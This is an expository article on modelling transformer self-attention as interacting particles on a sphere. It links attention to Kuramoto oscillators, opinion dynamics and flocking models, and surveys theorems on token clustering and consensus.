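# Kuramoto synchronisation, opinion dynamics and flocking as models of attention in transformers

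## Background: attention as particles that attract one another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector based on the others, and the network makes its prediction from the last layer's output. The vectors influence one another through an operation called attention. For each vector, attention computes a weighted average of the whole list, with the largest weights on the vectors that match it best.

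Scientists studied systems of this sort for decades before transformers existed. In 1975 the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published a model of oscillators that pull one another into a common rhythm. Later models described people who shift their opinions towards those of like-minded neighbours, and birds that turn to match the heading of their flock. In each model, many simple units keep moving towards an average of the others, and the mathematics concerns whether they end up together, in several groups, or still scattered. Since 2019 researchers have asked the same question about the vectors inside a transformer, and they have used some of the older results. Some of the older models match a simplified transformer exactly, some provide a theorem that applies to it, and others only resemble it.

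### What one layer does

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Here, a token is a vector that represents a piece of the input. In the original design it has 512 entries, which encode both the word and its position in the sentence. We write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the $n$ tokens and $d$ for the number of entries in each.

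Attention works with three learned matrices, the query matrix $Q$, the key matrix $K$ and the value matrix $V$. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query $Qx_i$ with the key $Kx_j$ of every token $j$. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the $n$ scores into positive shares that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

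$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, Qx_i\cdot Kx_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\, Qx_i\cdot Kx_k}}$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is token $j$'s share in the update of token $i$. The inverse temperature $\beta$, a term from statistical physics, sets how sharply the weights favour the best matches. If two tokens of length 1 are at right angles and $Q$ and $K$ are the identity matrix, each token scores 1 with itself and 0 with the other. At $\beta = 0$ each token splits its weight equally between the two. At $\beta = 1$ it puts 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other, and at $\beta = 5$ the other token's share drops below 0.01.

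The output of attention for token $i$ is the average $\sum_j A_{ij} V x_j$. The value matrix acts on each token before it enters the average, so $V$ decides in which direction the others move token $i$. The layer then adds this output to the old token instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection, and layer normalisation rescales the sum to a standard size so that the numbers do not grow out of control. In the original design the whole update reads

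$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_i + \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij} V x_j\Big).$$

After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately, so tokens interact only in the attention step. Working models run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices (the original transformer has eight heads). Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever token $j$ comes later in the text than token $i$.

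### Layers as time steps

Without the normalisation, the update adds to the old position a term that depends on the current positions. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, has the same form, since it adds the velocity multiplied by the time step to the old position. With a time step of 1, the attention output corresponds to the velocity and the layer number to time. Weinan E proposed this interpretation in 2017 for residual networks, which move a single vector at a time.

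A transformer moves $n$ vectors that act on each other. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, therefore treated the tokens as a collection of particles in space, and theirs is generally taken to be the first particle reading of the architecture. Their equation has two terms,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F\big(x_i, [x_1,\dots,x_n], t\big) + G(x_i,t),$$

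where $F$ is the influence of the other particles (attention) and $G$ is the motion that a particle would have on its own (the feed-forward network). A transformer layer applies $F$ first and then $G$. Numerical analysts know a more accurate order: half a step of $G$, a full step of $F$, then the other half of $G$. This reduces the error of a step of size $\gamma$ from order $\gamma^2$ to order $\gamma^3$. Lu and colleagues built networks in that order, kept the number of parameters the same, and got better accuracy on every task they tried. The result shows that the particle picture can suggest good designs. It is weaker evidence that a layer really behaves like a time step, since the new order might help for unrelated reasons.

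*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) multiplies each residual update by a factor $h$, so that a real layer corresponds to $h = 1$. As $h$ shrinks, a layer agrees with an Euler step up to an error of order $h^2$, provided that the layers are samples of maps that change regularly with depth. Ordinary training enforces neither condition, since $h$ stays at 1 and neighbouring layers can have quite different matrices. Treating layers as Euler steps still has practical uses at $h = 1$. For example, *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) treats the forward pass as an Euler scheme with step 1 and uses an algorithm for differential equations to process layers in parallel.

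### Tokens on a sphere

The comparison with particles also depends on normalisation, which commonly divides each token by its length and then multiplies the result by a learned diagonal matrix. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) replaced that matrix with the identity, which keeps every token on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1. They supported this simplification with measurements from a trained language model, ALBERT XLarge v2, whose diagonal entries have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of only 0.008. ALBERT is a favourable example because it uses the same matrices in every layer.

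In their earlier paper, *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues studied unnormalised tokens, which are not confined to a sphere. They found that the lengths of these tokens typically grow exponentially, so they had to rescale the tokens to prove that they gather into groups.

On the sphere, a small step followed by rescaling takes a simple form. If $x$ has length 1 and $a$ is the attention output, then

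$$\mathrm{Norm}(x + h a) = x + h\,P_x a + O(h^2), \qquad P_x a = a - (a\cdot x)\,x.$$

The operator $P_x$ removes the part of $a$ that points along $x$ and keeps the sideways part, so the token slides along the surface. At the real step size the neglected terms are not small. In the earlier example of two tokens at right angles, with $\beta = 1$ and all three matrices equal to the identity, one full layer reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 72. The differential equation, run for one unit of time, reduces it to about 55. The layer turns the tokens less because most of the attention output lies along the token itself. This lengthens the token to 1.75 before the rescaling, and the same sideways push turns a longer vector less. The tokens move in the same direction in both cases but at different speeds, so any rate stated in layers calls for caution.

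The dynamics also depend on where normalisation happens. The equation above matches the original transformer, which rescales each token after adding the attention output. GPT and LLaMA normalise only the input to attention and let the token change length. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, showed that the tokens' directions then follow the same velocity field, but with each token's velocity divided by its current length, so longer tokens turn more slowly. Because tokens differ in length, this changes their paths as well as their timing.

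A few networks do keep their tokens on the sphere. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters that rescale every token to length 1 after each step. The largest needed about half as much training text as a conventional counterpart to reach the same validation loss. The step sizes and matrices are learned.

### The SA and USA dynamics

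With all three matrices equal to the identity, the two idealisations together give the SA (self-attention) dynamics:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j\Big), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}.$$

On the sphere, $x_i\cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, so attention gives more weight to nearby tokens. Because $P_{x_i}x_i = 0$ and the weights sum to 1, the velocity can also be written as $P_{x_i}\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - x_i)$, so each token moves toward a weighted average of the others. This attraction depends on $V = I$; with $V = -I$, the tokens repel each other.

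The USA (unnormalised self-attention) dynamics replace the denominator $Z_i$ with the number of tokens:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j\Big).$$

USA makes the coefficients symmetric, so tokens $i$ and $j$ pull on each other equally, which makes proofs considerably easier. Under SA, $j$ can pull on $i$ harder than $i$ pulls on $j$, because each has its own denominator. However, USA is a further step away from real attention, since its coefficients no longer sum to 1 and close neighbours attract each other with a strength that grows like $e^\beta$.

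Both models leave out the learned matrices, the multiple heads, the feed-forward network and the causal mask. Rigollet (2026) calls them "minimal but faithful abstractions of self-attention" in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*. They are certainly minimal, but whether they are faithful depends on the property being studied. The most serious omission is probably $V$, because a learned $V$ can push a token in a direction where no other token lies.

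Many authors add back one omitted part of the transformer at a time. Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field Token Steering*, survey the assumptions about $Q$, $K$ and $V$ in this literature, which range from matrices that stay the same at every depth to the special case where $Q^\top K$ is symmetric and equal to $V$. They assume only that the matrices vary continuously with depth. Latifi Jebelli (2026), in *On Transformer Dynamics*, keeps the causal mask by summing only over $j \le i$, and represents the feed-forward network by a fixed vector field. The simplest setting is still common. For example, the theorems in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) concern an infinitely deep network with one head, no feed-forward layers and no mask.

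### Consensus, clusters and energy

Tokens reach consensus, or synchronise, when they all converge to one common point:

$$\|x_i(t) - x_j(t)\| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty, \text{ for every pair } i, j.$$

A cluster is a set $C$ of tokens that have come to nearly the same point. Formally, there is a small $\varepsilon$ such that $\|x_i - x_j\| \le \varepsilon$ for all $i, j$ in $C$, while every token outside $C$ is much further than $\varepsilon$ from those in $C$. Consensus is a single cluster containing every token.

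One quantity tracks the progress towards either state. The interaction energy is

$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j)}{2\beta}, \qquad i, j = 1,\dots,n.$$

It grows as tokens draw together and reaches its maximum, $e^\beta/2\beta$, when they all coincide. Geshkovski and colleagues showed that it never falls along the SA dynamics. In particle form their calculation gives

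$$\frac{dE_\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i \left\|\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The tokens move so that the energy increases, whereas a physicist would more often expect it to decrease. Under USA they move in the direction of steepest increase. The same is true under SA, but only if the length of each token's step is measured with the extra weight $Z_i$. An energy that always rises does not by itself prove consensus, because the tokens can stop short of consensus at a point where the gradient is zero, or take an enormous time to cross a region where it is nearly zero.

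### From a list of tokens to a density

Current models accept as many as a million tokens at once, and following each one separately is hopeless on paper. The mean-field limit replaces the list with a density $\mu_t$, which records what share of the tokens sits in each region of the sphere at time $t$. The sums become integrals, and SA turns into

$$\partial_t \mu_t + \operatorname{div}\big(\mu_t\, v_t\big) = 0, \qquad v_t(x) = P_x\left(\frac{\int e^{\beta\, x\cdot y}\,y\,d\mu_t(y)}{\int e^{\beta\, x\cdot y}\,d\mu_t(y)}\right).$$

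This is the continuity equation of fluid mechanics. No mass appears or vanishes, and the mass at $x$ moves with velocity $v_t(x)$, which depends on where all the other mass is. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) had already written attention this way, without restricting the particles to a sphere. It also proved that softmax attention is not a steepest-descent flow in the standard geometry of probability distributions, where distance measures how far mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. A variant whose attention weights sum to 1 over both rows and columns is such a flow when the matrices are suitably symmetric. Geshkovski and colleagues chose a simpler fix, USA.

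The justification for the limit is a classical estimate. If $\mu_n$ denotes the distribution of $n$ actual tokens, then

$$W_1(\mu_n(t), \mu(t)) \le e^{Ct}\, W_1(\mu_n(0), \mu(0)),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $W_1$ is the smallest average distance over which one must move mass to turn one distribution into the other. A good match at the start thus stays good for a while. Geshkovski and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The bound deteriorates exponentially with time, and for randomly placed tokens the initial mismatch shrinks only like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. With $d = 512$, that factor for a million tokens is still about 0.97, so at realistic sizes the estimate guarantees almost nothing. Other ways of measuring the distance remove the dependence on dimension in some cases. The density picture may well be accurate for real networks, but this argument does not establish it.

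### Why oscillators, opinions and flocks

Models of collective behaviour have long used the form $\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - x_i)$, in which each unit moves towards the others with weights that depend on how close they are. On a circle with $\beta = 0$, SA is the Kuramoto model with identical oscillators. In Ulrich Krause's opinion model, the weights fall with distance and sum to 1 for each person, much as attention weights do for each token. The flocking models of Vicsek and of Cucker and Smale average headings or velocities over neighbours.

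Some proofs carry over from the older models along with their mathematical form. Rigollet traces the main consensus theorem for attention on spheres to a 2017 study of synchronisation. Geshkovski and colleagues drew these parallels in both of their 2023 papers, but also noted their limits. Attention combines motion on a sphere with adjustable parameters inside the weighting function, and none of the opinion models they cite has both. In the earlier paper, they found that tools from the older models could not handle the learned matrices, and that different choices of those matrices produce very different patterns of clusters.

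## Kuramoto oscillators and tokens on a circle

Kuramoto's oscillators, which can model flashing fireflies or beating heart cells, match attention exactly in one very simplified case, where tokens have only two entries, there are no learned matrices and β = 0. For other values of β, the oscillator literature provides methods of proof more than finished theorems. Mathematicians have used these methods to show that tokens on a circle reach consensus for every β ≥ 0, although this can take a very long time.

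### The model and its threshold

The state of an oscillator is its phase, an angle $\theta_i$ that marks how far it has got through its cycle. On its own, oscillator $i$ turns at a constant speed $\omega_i$, its natural frequency. Kuramoto let every pair interact through the sine of their phase difference:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + K\,\frac{\sin(\theta_1 - \theta_i) + \dots + \sin(\theta_n - \theta_i)}{n}.$$

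The number $K > 0$ is the coupling strength, not the key matrix. If oscillator $j$ is slightly ahead of $i$, the sine is positive and $i$ speeds up. The different frequencies drive the phases apart while the coupling draws them together, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

The order parameter $r$ measures that outcome. It is the length of the average of all the unit vectors, and $\psi$ is the direction of that average:

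$$r\,(\cos\psi,\ \sin\psi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n (\cos\theta_j,\ \sin\theta_j).$$

When the phases balance out around the circle, $r = 0$, and when they all coincide, $r = 1$. With this definition the sum over all the other oscillators collapses to a single term,

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + K r \sin(\psi - \theta_i),$$

so each oscillator responds only to the average. The pull $Kr$ grows as the population becomes more aligned, which makes synchronisation self-reinforcing once it gets going.

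*The Kuramoto model*, a 2005 review by Acebrón, Bonilla and colleagues, sets out how Kuramoto found the point where this happens. Take infinitely many oscillators whose frequencies have a density $g(\omega)$ that is symmetric about its peak at zero, and suppose that $r$ has settled to a constant. An oscillator with $|\omega_i| < Kr$ can come to rest at the angle where $Kr\sin(\theta_i - \psi) = \omega_i$, because there the pull cancels its own rotation. Faster oscillators keep turning, and by symmetry their contributions to the average cancel. The resting oscillators must therefore produce all of $r$ by themselves. One with frequency $\omega$ contributes the cosine of its angle to the average direction, which is $\sqrt{1-(\omega/Kr)^2}$, so

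$$r = \int_{-Kr}^{Kr} \sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{\omega}{Kr}\Big)^2}\;\, g(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

The value $r = 0$ is always a solution, since the range of integration is then empty. To find where a second solution appears, let $r$ shrink towards zero. Within the narrow range that remains, $g(\omega)$ is practically equal to $g(0)$, and the integral comes to $\pi g(0) K r/2$. Setting this equal to $r$ gives the critical coupling

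$$K_c = \frac{2}{\pi g(0)}.$$

For a Gaussian spread of frequencies with standard deviation $\sigma$, $K_c$ is about $1.6\sigma$. Below $K_c$, the only steady state of this kind has $r = 0$. Above $K_c$, some oscillators lock together while the rest drift, and $r$ rises steeply at first, reaching $r \approx 0.38$ in the Gaussian case when $K$ is 5% above $K_c$. As $K$ grows, $r$ approaches 1.

This calculation identifies the possible steady states, but it does not prove that the oscillators settle into them. Below the threshold, each oscillator keeps turning at nearly its own speed, and $r$ decays only because the phases spread out, so the usual linear test for stability is inconclusive. Steven Strogatz's review *From Kuramoto to Crawford* covers 25 years of work on this problem, including the wrong turns.

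Chiba (2010), in *A proof of the Kuramoto conjecture for a bifurcation structure*, proved the conjecture for Gaussian frequencies and for frequency densities that are rational functions with a single symmetric peak. For infinitely many oscillators whose phases start out nearly evenly spread, $r$ decays to zero exponentially if $K < K_c$, and tends to a positive constant that grows like $\sqrt{K - K_c}$ if $K$ is slightly above $K_c$. Chiba left open what happens from arbitrary starting phases.

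### Identical oscillators climb an energy

If the frequencies lie closer together, $g(0)$ is larger and the threshold is lower. When they are all equal, the threshold is zero, so any positive coupling is enough. In a frame rotating at the common frequency, the natural rotation disappears and $K$ only sets the unit of time.

What remains is a system that climbs an energy. Geshkovski and colleagues write it as

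$$F = \frac{K}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{K r^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\right)^2 \ge 0.$$

So $r$ never falls. The oscillators stop moving only if $r = 0$ or every oscillator is either at $\psi$ or exactly opposite it. The states with $r = 0$ have the lowest possible energy, so a population that starts with $r > 0$ cannot end in one. An oscillator exactly opposite $\psi$ is not pulled in either direction, but after even the slightest displacement it moves round to join the others.

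An earlier theorem had allowed for one oscillator ending up opposite all the others. Geshkovski and colleagues ruled this out for almost every start, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero when the starting positions are random. Reaching consensus from almost every start is called global synchronisation.

### From tokens to angles

Tokens with two entries and length 1 lie on a circle, so an angle describes each of them completely: $x_i = (\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$. The only direction in which $x_i$ can move is along the tangent $u_i = (-\sin\theta_i, \cos\theta_i)$, and its velocity is $(d\theta_i/dt)\,u_i$. The USA dynamics need two quantities. The similarity of two tokens is

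$$x_i \cdot x_j = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

and the part of $x_j$ that remains after the projection $P_{x_i}$ is

$$P_{x_i}x_j = (x_j\cdot u_i)\,u_i = \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)\,u_i.$$

Substituting both gives

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)}\,\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

At β = 0 the exponential equals 1, and the equation is exactly the Kuramoto model with $\omega_i = 0$ and $K = 1$. SA has $Z_i$ in place of $n$, but $Z_i = n$ at β = 0, so the match holds for both models. However, β = 0 is the only value at which similarity has no effect on the attention weights, which all equal $1/n$.

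For β > 0 the equation belongs to the wider family of Kuramoto–Daido models, in which an arbitrary function of the phase difference replaces the sine. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) notes that the same holds for attention functions other than the exponential. The order parameter is no longer sufficient, because the pull $\sin x\, e^{\beta\cos x}$ is a mixture of $\sin x$, $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, and each term has its own average. At β = 4 the $\sin 2x$ term is already larger than the $\sin x$ term.

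The natural frequencies have no counterpart in attention. A token on its own does not move under SA or USA, and a transformer layer applies the same matrices to every token, so no token has its own speed. Without a spread of frequencies there is no threshold, so the best-known fact about the Kuramoto model, the formula for $K_c$, does not apply to these dynamics. Raising β confines the attraction to close neighbours and delays consensus, so β is not a coupling strength like $K$, which brings oscillators into step when raised. A threshold does reappear once random noise acts on the tokens, as a later section explains.

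### Three tokens

Consider tokens at 0°, 40° and 160°. Their velocities, in radians per unit of time and positive towards larger angles, are:

| | Token at 0° | Token at 40° | Token at 160° |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (USA and SA) | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| β = 4, USA | 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.04 |
| β = 4, SA | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.002 |

At β = 0, the order parameter determines every velocity in the first row. The average of the three vectors has length $r = 0.43$ and points at 50°, so token $i$ has velocity $0.43\sin(50° - \theta_i)$. The token at 40° is close to the average direction and barely moves, while the one at 160° moves fastest.

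At β = 4 the factor $e^{\beta\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)}$ is about 21 for the tokens at 0° and 40°, 0.14 for those at 40° and 160°, and 0.02 for those at 0° and 160°. The token at 40° now turns back towards the one at 0°, and these two barely affect the token at 160°.

Under USA, any two tokens pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, so the mean angle stays at 66.7° and all three tokens eventually meet there, at β = 0 as well as at β = 4. The time this takes depends strongly on β. At β = 4, the near pair comes within one degree after about 0.12 units of time, and the last token joins them after about 8.6. At β = 9, the last token takes about 200.

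Tokens move more slowly under SA because its denominator includes each token's large weight on itself. At β = 4 the near pair takes about 4 units of time to merge, and the full merger takes about 190. If one layer counts as one unit, 190 is far more than the 24 layers of ALBERT XLarge, the trained model that Geshkovski and colleagues examined. In a network of that depth, the near pair would merge and the token at 160° would stay roughly where it started.

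The example is simple because it uses identity matrices. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) also starts from three tokens on a circle, but with general query, key and value matrices.

### Consensus for small and for very large β

Geshkovski and colleagues conjectured that tokens on a circle synchronise globally for every β ≥ 0. The proofs all follow a plan from the study of oscillators and optimisation. The tokens move uphill on the interaction energy, and a theorem of Łojasiewicz guarantees that such a system converges to a single resting point. Another theorem shows that the starting positions that lead to an unstable resting point, meaning one with an uphill direction, have probability zero. It remains to show that consensus is the only resting point without an uphill direction.

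The plan also explains why results for USA carry over to SA, which climbs the same energy with a different measure of step length. Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions*, point out that the choice of measure changes neither the resting points nor whether an uphill direction exists at each one. Every result below about where a finite number of tokens end up therefore covers both models, but the speeds differ, as the table shows.

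The original proof by Geshkovski and colleagues for small β needed β to be below a constant divided by $n$, which leaves almost nothing when there are many tokens. Criscitiello and colleagues extended the range to β ≤ 1 for any $n$. Their condition concerns the power series of the attention function,

$$e^{\beta t} = 1 + \beta t + \frac{\beta^2}{2}t^2 + \frac{\beta^3}{6}t^3 + \dots,$$

whose coefficients must not increase from one term to the next. That is the case exactly when β ≤ 1. Under this condition, they showed that moving all the tokens slightly in the direction of their average raises the energy, unless the tokens already lie within one half of the circle. Tokens in one half always merge, because those at the two ends feel a pull only inwards.

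The argument for very large β goes back to Geshkovski and colleagues. Let $f(x) = \sin x\, e^{\beta\cos x}$ be the pull between two tokens at separation $x$. The pull grows with distance up to some separation $\tau$, which is 90° for β = 0, 39° for β = 2 and 28° for β = 4, and weakens beyond it. Suppose a token midway between two others slips slightly towards one of them. If its distance to each is less than $\tau$, the farther token pulls harder and brings it back, as a stretched spring would. If the distance is greater than $\tau$, the nearer token pulls harder and the token keeps moving towards it.

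A token at stable rest must therefore have at least one other token within $\tau$, since otherwise even the smallest displacement would grow. By the same reasoning, another token must lie within $\tau$ of one of that pair, and so on until the chain includes all $n$ tokens. The chain is shorter than $n\tau$, so if $n\tau < \pi$, the tokens fit into one half of the circle and must coincide. Because $\tau$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, this argument works for $\beta \ge n^2/\pi^2$, the explicit threshold that Criscitiello and colleagues give. For 1,000 tokens the threshold is about 101,000, so these two results left values of $\beta$ between 1 and 101,000 open.

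The gap mattered because consensus on a circle can fail. Criscitiello and colleagues replaced the exponential with a smoothed ramp, under which two tokens attract each other only if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds a cutoff. Five tokens at the corners of a regular pentagon are then attracted almost only to their two nearest neighbours. The pulls from the two sides balance, and within their range they grow with distance, so the tokens return to a regular pentagon after a small disturbance. They proved that for a suitable ramp and any $n \ge 5$, tokens started at random have a positive probability of never reaching consensus. The ramp is increasing and convex, like the exponential, so a proof of consensus for attention must use a more specific property of the exponential.

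### A criterion on the third derivative

Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, found a property that works, and with it they proved the conjecture for every β ≥ 0. Their criterion applies to any smooth pull $f$ of the form $\sin x$ times an analytic function of $\cos x$:

$$\tau\int |f'''(x)|_+\,dx \;\le\; \Big(4+\frac{2\tau}{\pi}\Big)\, f'(0).$$

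The integral runs once around the circle, $|f'''|_+$ equals $f'''$ where $f'''$ is positive and zero elsewhere, and $\tau$ is again the separation beyond which the pull weakens. If the inequality holds, the tokens synchronise globally.

To see where a third derivative comes from, suppose that the tokens have come to stable rest at several different points. Let $\chi(x) = \sum_j f(x - x_j)$ be the total pull at position $x$, counted as positive when it acts towards smaller angles. At each token $\chi$ is zero, because the token is at rest. Its slope there is at least $f'(0)$, because otherwise a small displacement of that token would grow. The graph of $\chi$ thus crosses zero upwards at every token. Between two neighbours it has to rise, fall below zero and rise again, and it can bend that much within a short gap only if its third derivative is large. Integration by parts makes this exact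 for neighbours at $a$ and $b$:

$$\chi'(a) + \chi'(b) = \int_a^b \chi'''(x)\,\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}\,dx.$$

The fraction under the integral is at most a quarter of the gap $b - a$. At most one gap can be wider than $\tau$. If there were two, a line through both would split the tokens into two groups more than $\tau$ apart, and the groups could slide together.

If no gap is wider, summing the equation over all the gaps makes the left side at least $2n f'(0)$ and the right side at most $\tfrac{\tau}{4}\, n\int|f'''|_+$, so $\tau\int|f'''|_+$ must be at least $8f'(0)$. Allowing for one wide gap lowers the 8 to the expression in the criterion. If $\tau\int|f'''|_+$ is below this bound, the tokens cannot have come to rest at different points.

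The number of tokens cancels from this comparison, which is the main advance over the chain argument. For the Kuramoto model, $f = \sin x$, the left side is $\pi \approx 3.14$ and the right side is 5. As β grows, $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ while the integral, relative to $f'(0)$, grows like $\sqrt{\beta}$. Their product tends to about 3.5, and Polyanskiy and colleagues proved that it stays below 4 for every β ≥ 0.

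### Negative β

The criterion also covers slightly negative values of β. When β is negative, tokens still attract each other, but the largest weights go to the most dissimilar tokens. Polyanskiy and colleagues proved global synchronisation for β ≥ −0.16, for both SA and USA, and their numerical check of the criterion suggests that it holds down to about −0.25.

Below −2/3 global synchronisation fails in both models, provided that $n$ is divisible by 3 or large enough. A simple configuration accounts for that number. Put three equal groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The slope of the pull at 120° is

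$$f'(120°) = -\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac34\beta\right)e^{-\beta/2},$$

which is positive exactly when β < −2/3. The groups then hold each other in place like springs, and a positive fraction of random starts ends in a state of this kind. Polyanskiy and colleagues leave the range between −2/3 and −0.25 undecided.

### Infinitely many tokens and incomplete networks

These theorems fix the number of tokens and then let time go to infinity. Rigollet reports a weaker result for the mean-field limit, where the number of tokens goes to infinity first. A density of tokens whose average is not zero converges exponentially fast to a single point if β is below a bound that depends on the starting density. Above that bound consensus can fail, and one explicit starting density on the circle ends in several clusters when β is large.

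The finite theorem still holds for any list of tokens drawn from that density, so the time the tokens need to merge must grow without limit as the list gets longer. For long inputs, then, we can predict little about what happens within a fixed number of layers from the guarantee of eventual consensus. Rigollet also remarks that the circle has no direct practical relevance to transformers, whose tokens have hundreds or thousands of entries, but values it for intuition and tools.

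The theorems for all β ≥ 0 also assume that every token interacts with every other. Oscillator researchers have studied incomplete networks further, though mostly with plain sine coupling. Identical oscillators in a ring, each linked only to its nearest neighbours, can settle with their phases wound evenly around the circle instead of synchronising. Criscitiello and colleagues cite work that found such stable states in large rings where each oscillator is linked to up to about 68% of the others. Without a causal mask, tokens that attend only to a window of nearby words could get stuck in the same way at β = 0 if the text closed into a ring.

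A network of oscillators synchronises from almost every starting state if each oscillator is linked to a large enough share of the others, however the links are arranged. Successive theorems lowered the share known to be sufficient from 94% to 75%. Polyanskiy and colleagues mention a conjecture that 75% was the exact limit, but Lepsveridze and Zhang (2026), in *Graphs with connectivity 3/4 − ε are globally synchronizing*, disproved it by showing that a slightly smaller share is enough. The layout of the links matters so much because phases spread all the way around a circle can get stuck in that arrangement. On a sphere of higher dimension, such a ring can slide over a pole and shrink to a point, and any connected network synchronises.

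## Consensus on higher-dimensional spheres

Consensus is easier to prove for tokens with three or more entries, which move on a sphere instead of a circle. In 2016, a year before the first transformer, control engineers proved a theorem that covers SA and USA for every β ≥ 0 and relies on almost no properties of the exponential. The theorem applies to a fixed number of tokens over unlimited time, and only part of its proof also applies to a density of tokens.

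### The Kuramoto model on a sphere

To move the Kuramoto model to a sphere, replace each phase with a unit vector $x_i$ that has $d$ entries:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \Omega_i x_i + K\,P_{x_i} m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n x_j.$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ replaces the natural frequency. It is antisymmetric, so on its own it rotates particle $i$ at a constant speed. The equation is called the Lohe model, after the physicist Max Lohe. For $d = 2$, the matrix has a single free entry, $\omega_i$, and the equation reduces to Kuramoto's.

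As on the circle, each particle responds only to the average $m$. At β = 0, SA and USA are both exactly this model with $\Omega_i = 0$ and $K = 1$, in every dimension. When β > 0, the match is again no longer exact.

### A theorem from control engineering

Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016), in *Almost Global Consensus on the n-Sphere*, studied agents that each control a direction, such as the axis along which a vehicle points. Each agent senses only its neighbours in a network and turns towards a weighted sum of their directions:

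$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neighbours of } i} f(s_{ij})\,x_j, \qquad s_{ij} = 1 - x_i\cdot x_j.$$

The number $s_{ij}$ measures how far apart two agents point, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. The function $f$ must be positive and analytic, which means that a power series represents it near every point, and it must satisfy

$$(d-3+s)\,f(s) \;>\; s(2-s)\,f'(s) \qquad\text{for } 0 < s \le 2.$$

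Markdahl and colleagues proved that, for $d \ge 3$, the agents reach consensus from almost every starting configuration on any connected, undirected network.

USA fits this form with $f(s) = e^{\beta(1-s)}/n$, for which $f' = -\beta f$. Dividing the condition by $f$ leaves

$$d - 3 + s + \beta s(2-s) > 0,$$

which holds for every $d \ge 3$ and every β ≥ 0. The condition even leaves room for some negative values of β, down to −1/2 when $d = 3$ and to about −510 when $d = 512$. The conclusion carries over to SA, as it did on the circle.

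Geshkovski and colleagues learned of this theorem only after posting the first version of their paper, which left a gap between small and very large β. They attribute the oversight to their focus on the circle, where the natural way to disturb a resting configuration is to move some tokens and hold the others still. Criscitiello and colleagues later gave a short separate proof, which assumes that the attention weight between two tokens is positive and does not decrease as they become more similar.

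Consensus can fail if either condition is dropped. The weight $3t^2 + 0.1$, where $t$ is the similarity, is positive but also large for opposite tokens, and four tokens can settle at the corners of a tetrahedron. The weight $t$ is negative for dissimilar tokens, and the tokens end up equal only up to sign, usually in two opposite groups.

The theorem holds for any connected network, so rings of neighbouring tokens, which can get stuck on a circle, reach consensus on a higher-dimensional sphere. It does not cover causal masking, which makes attention one-sided.

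Markdahl and colleagues also ran simulations on three incomplete networks, with constant weights and 10,000 random starts for each. The agents failed to reach consensus 1,504, 2,173 and 2,126 times on the circle, and never on the sphere with $d = 3$.

### Why the tokens settle at one configuration

The proof begins with the interaction energy, which never falls and has an upper limit, so the tokens must slow down. This alone does not guarantee that they stop, because rotating all the tokens together leaves the energy unchanged. The whole arrangement could in principle keep drifting round the sphere for ever, more and more slowly.

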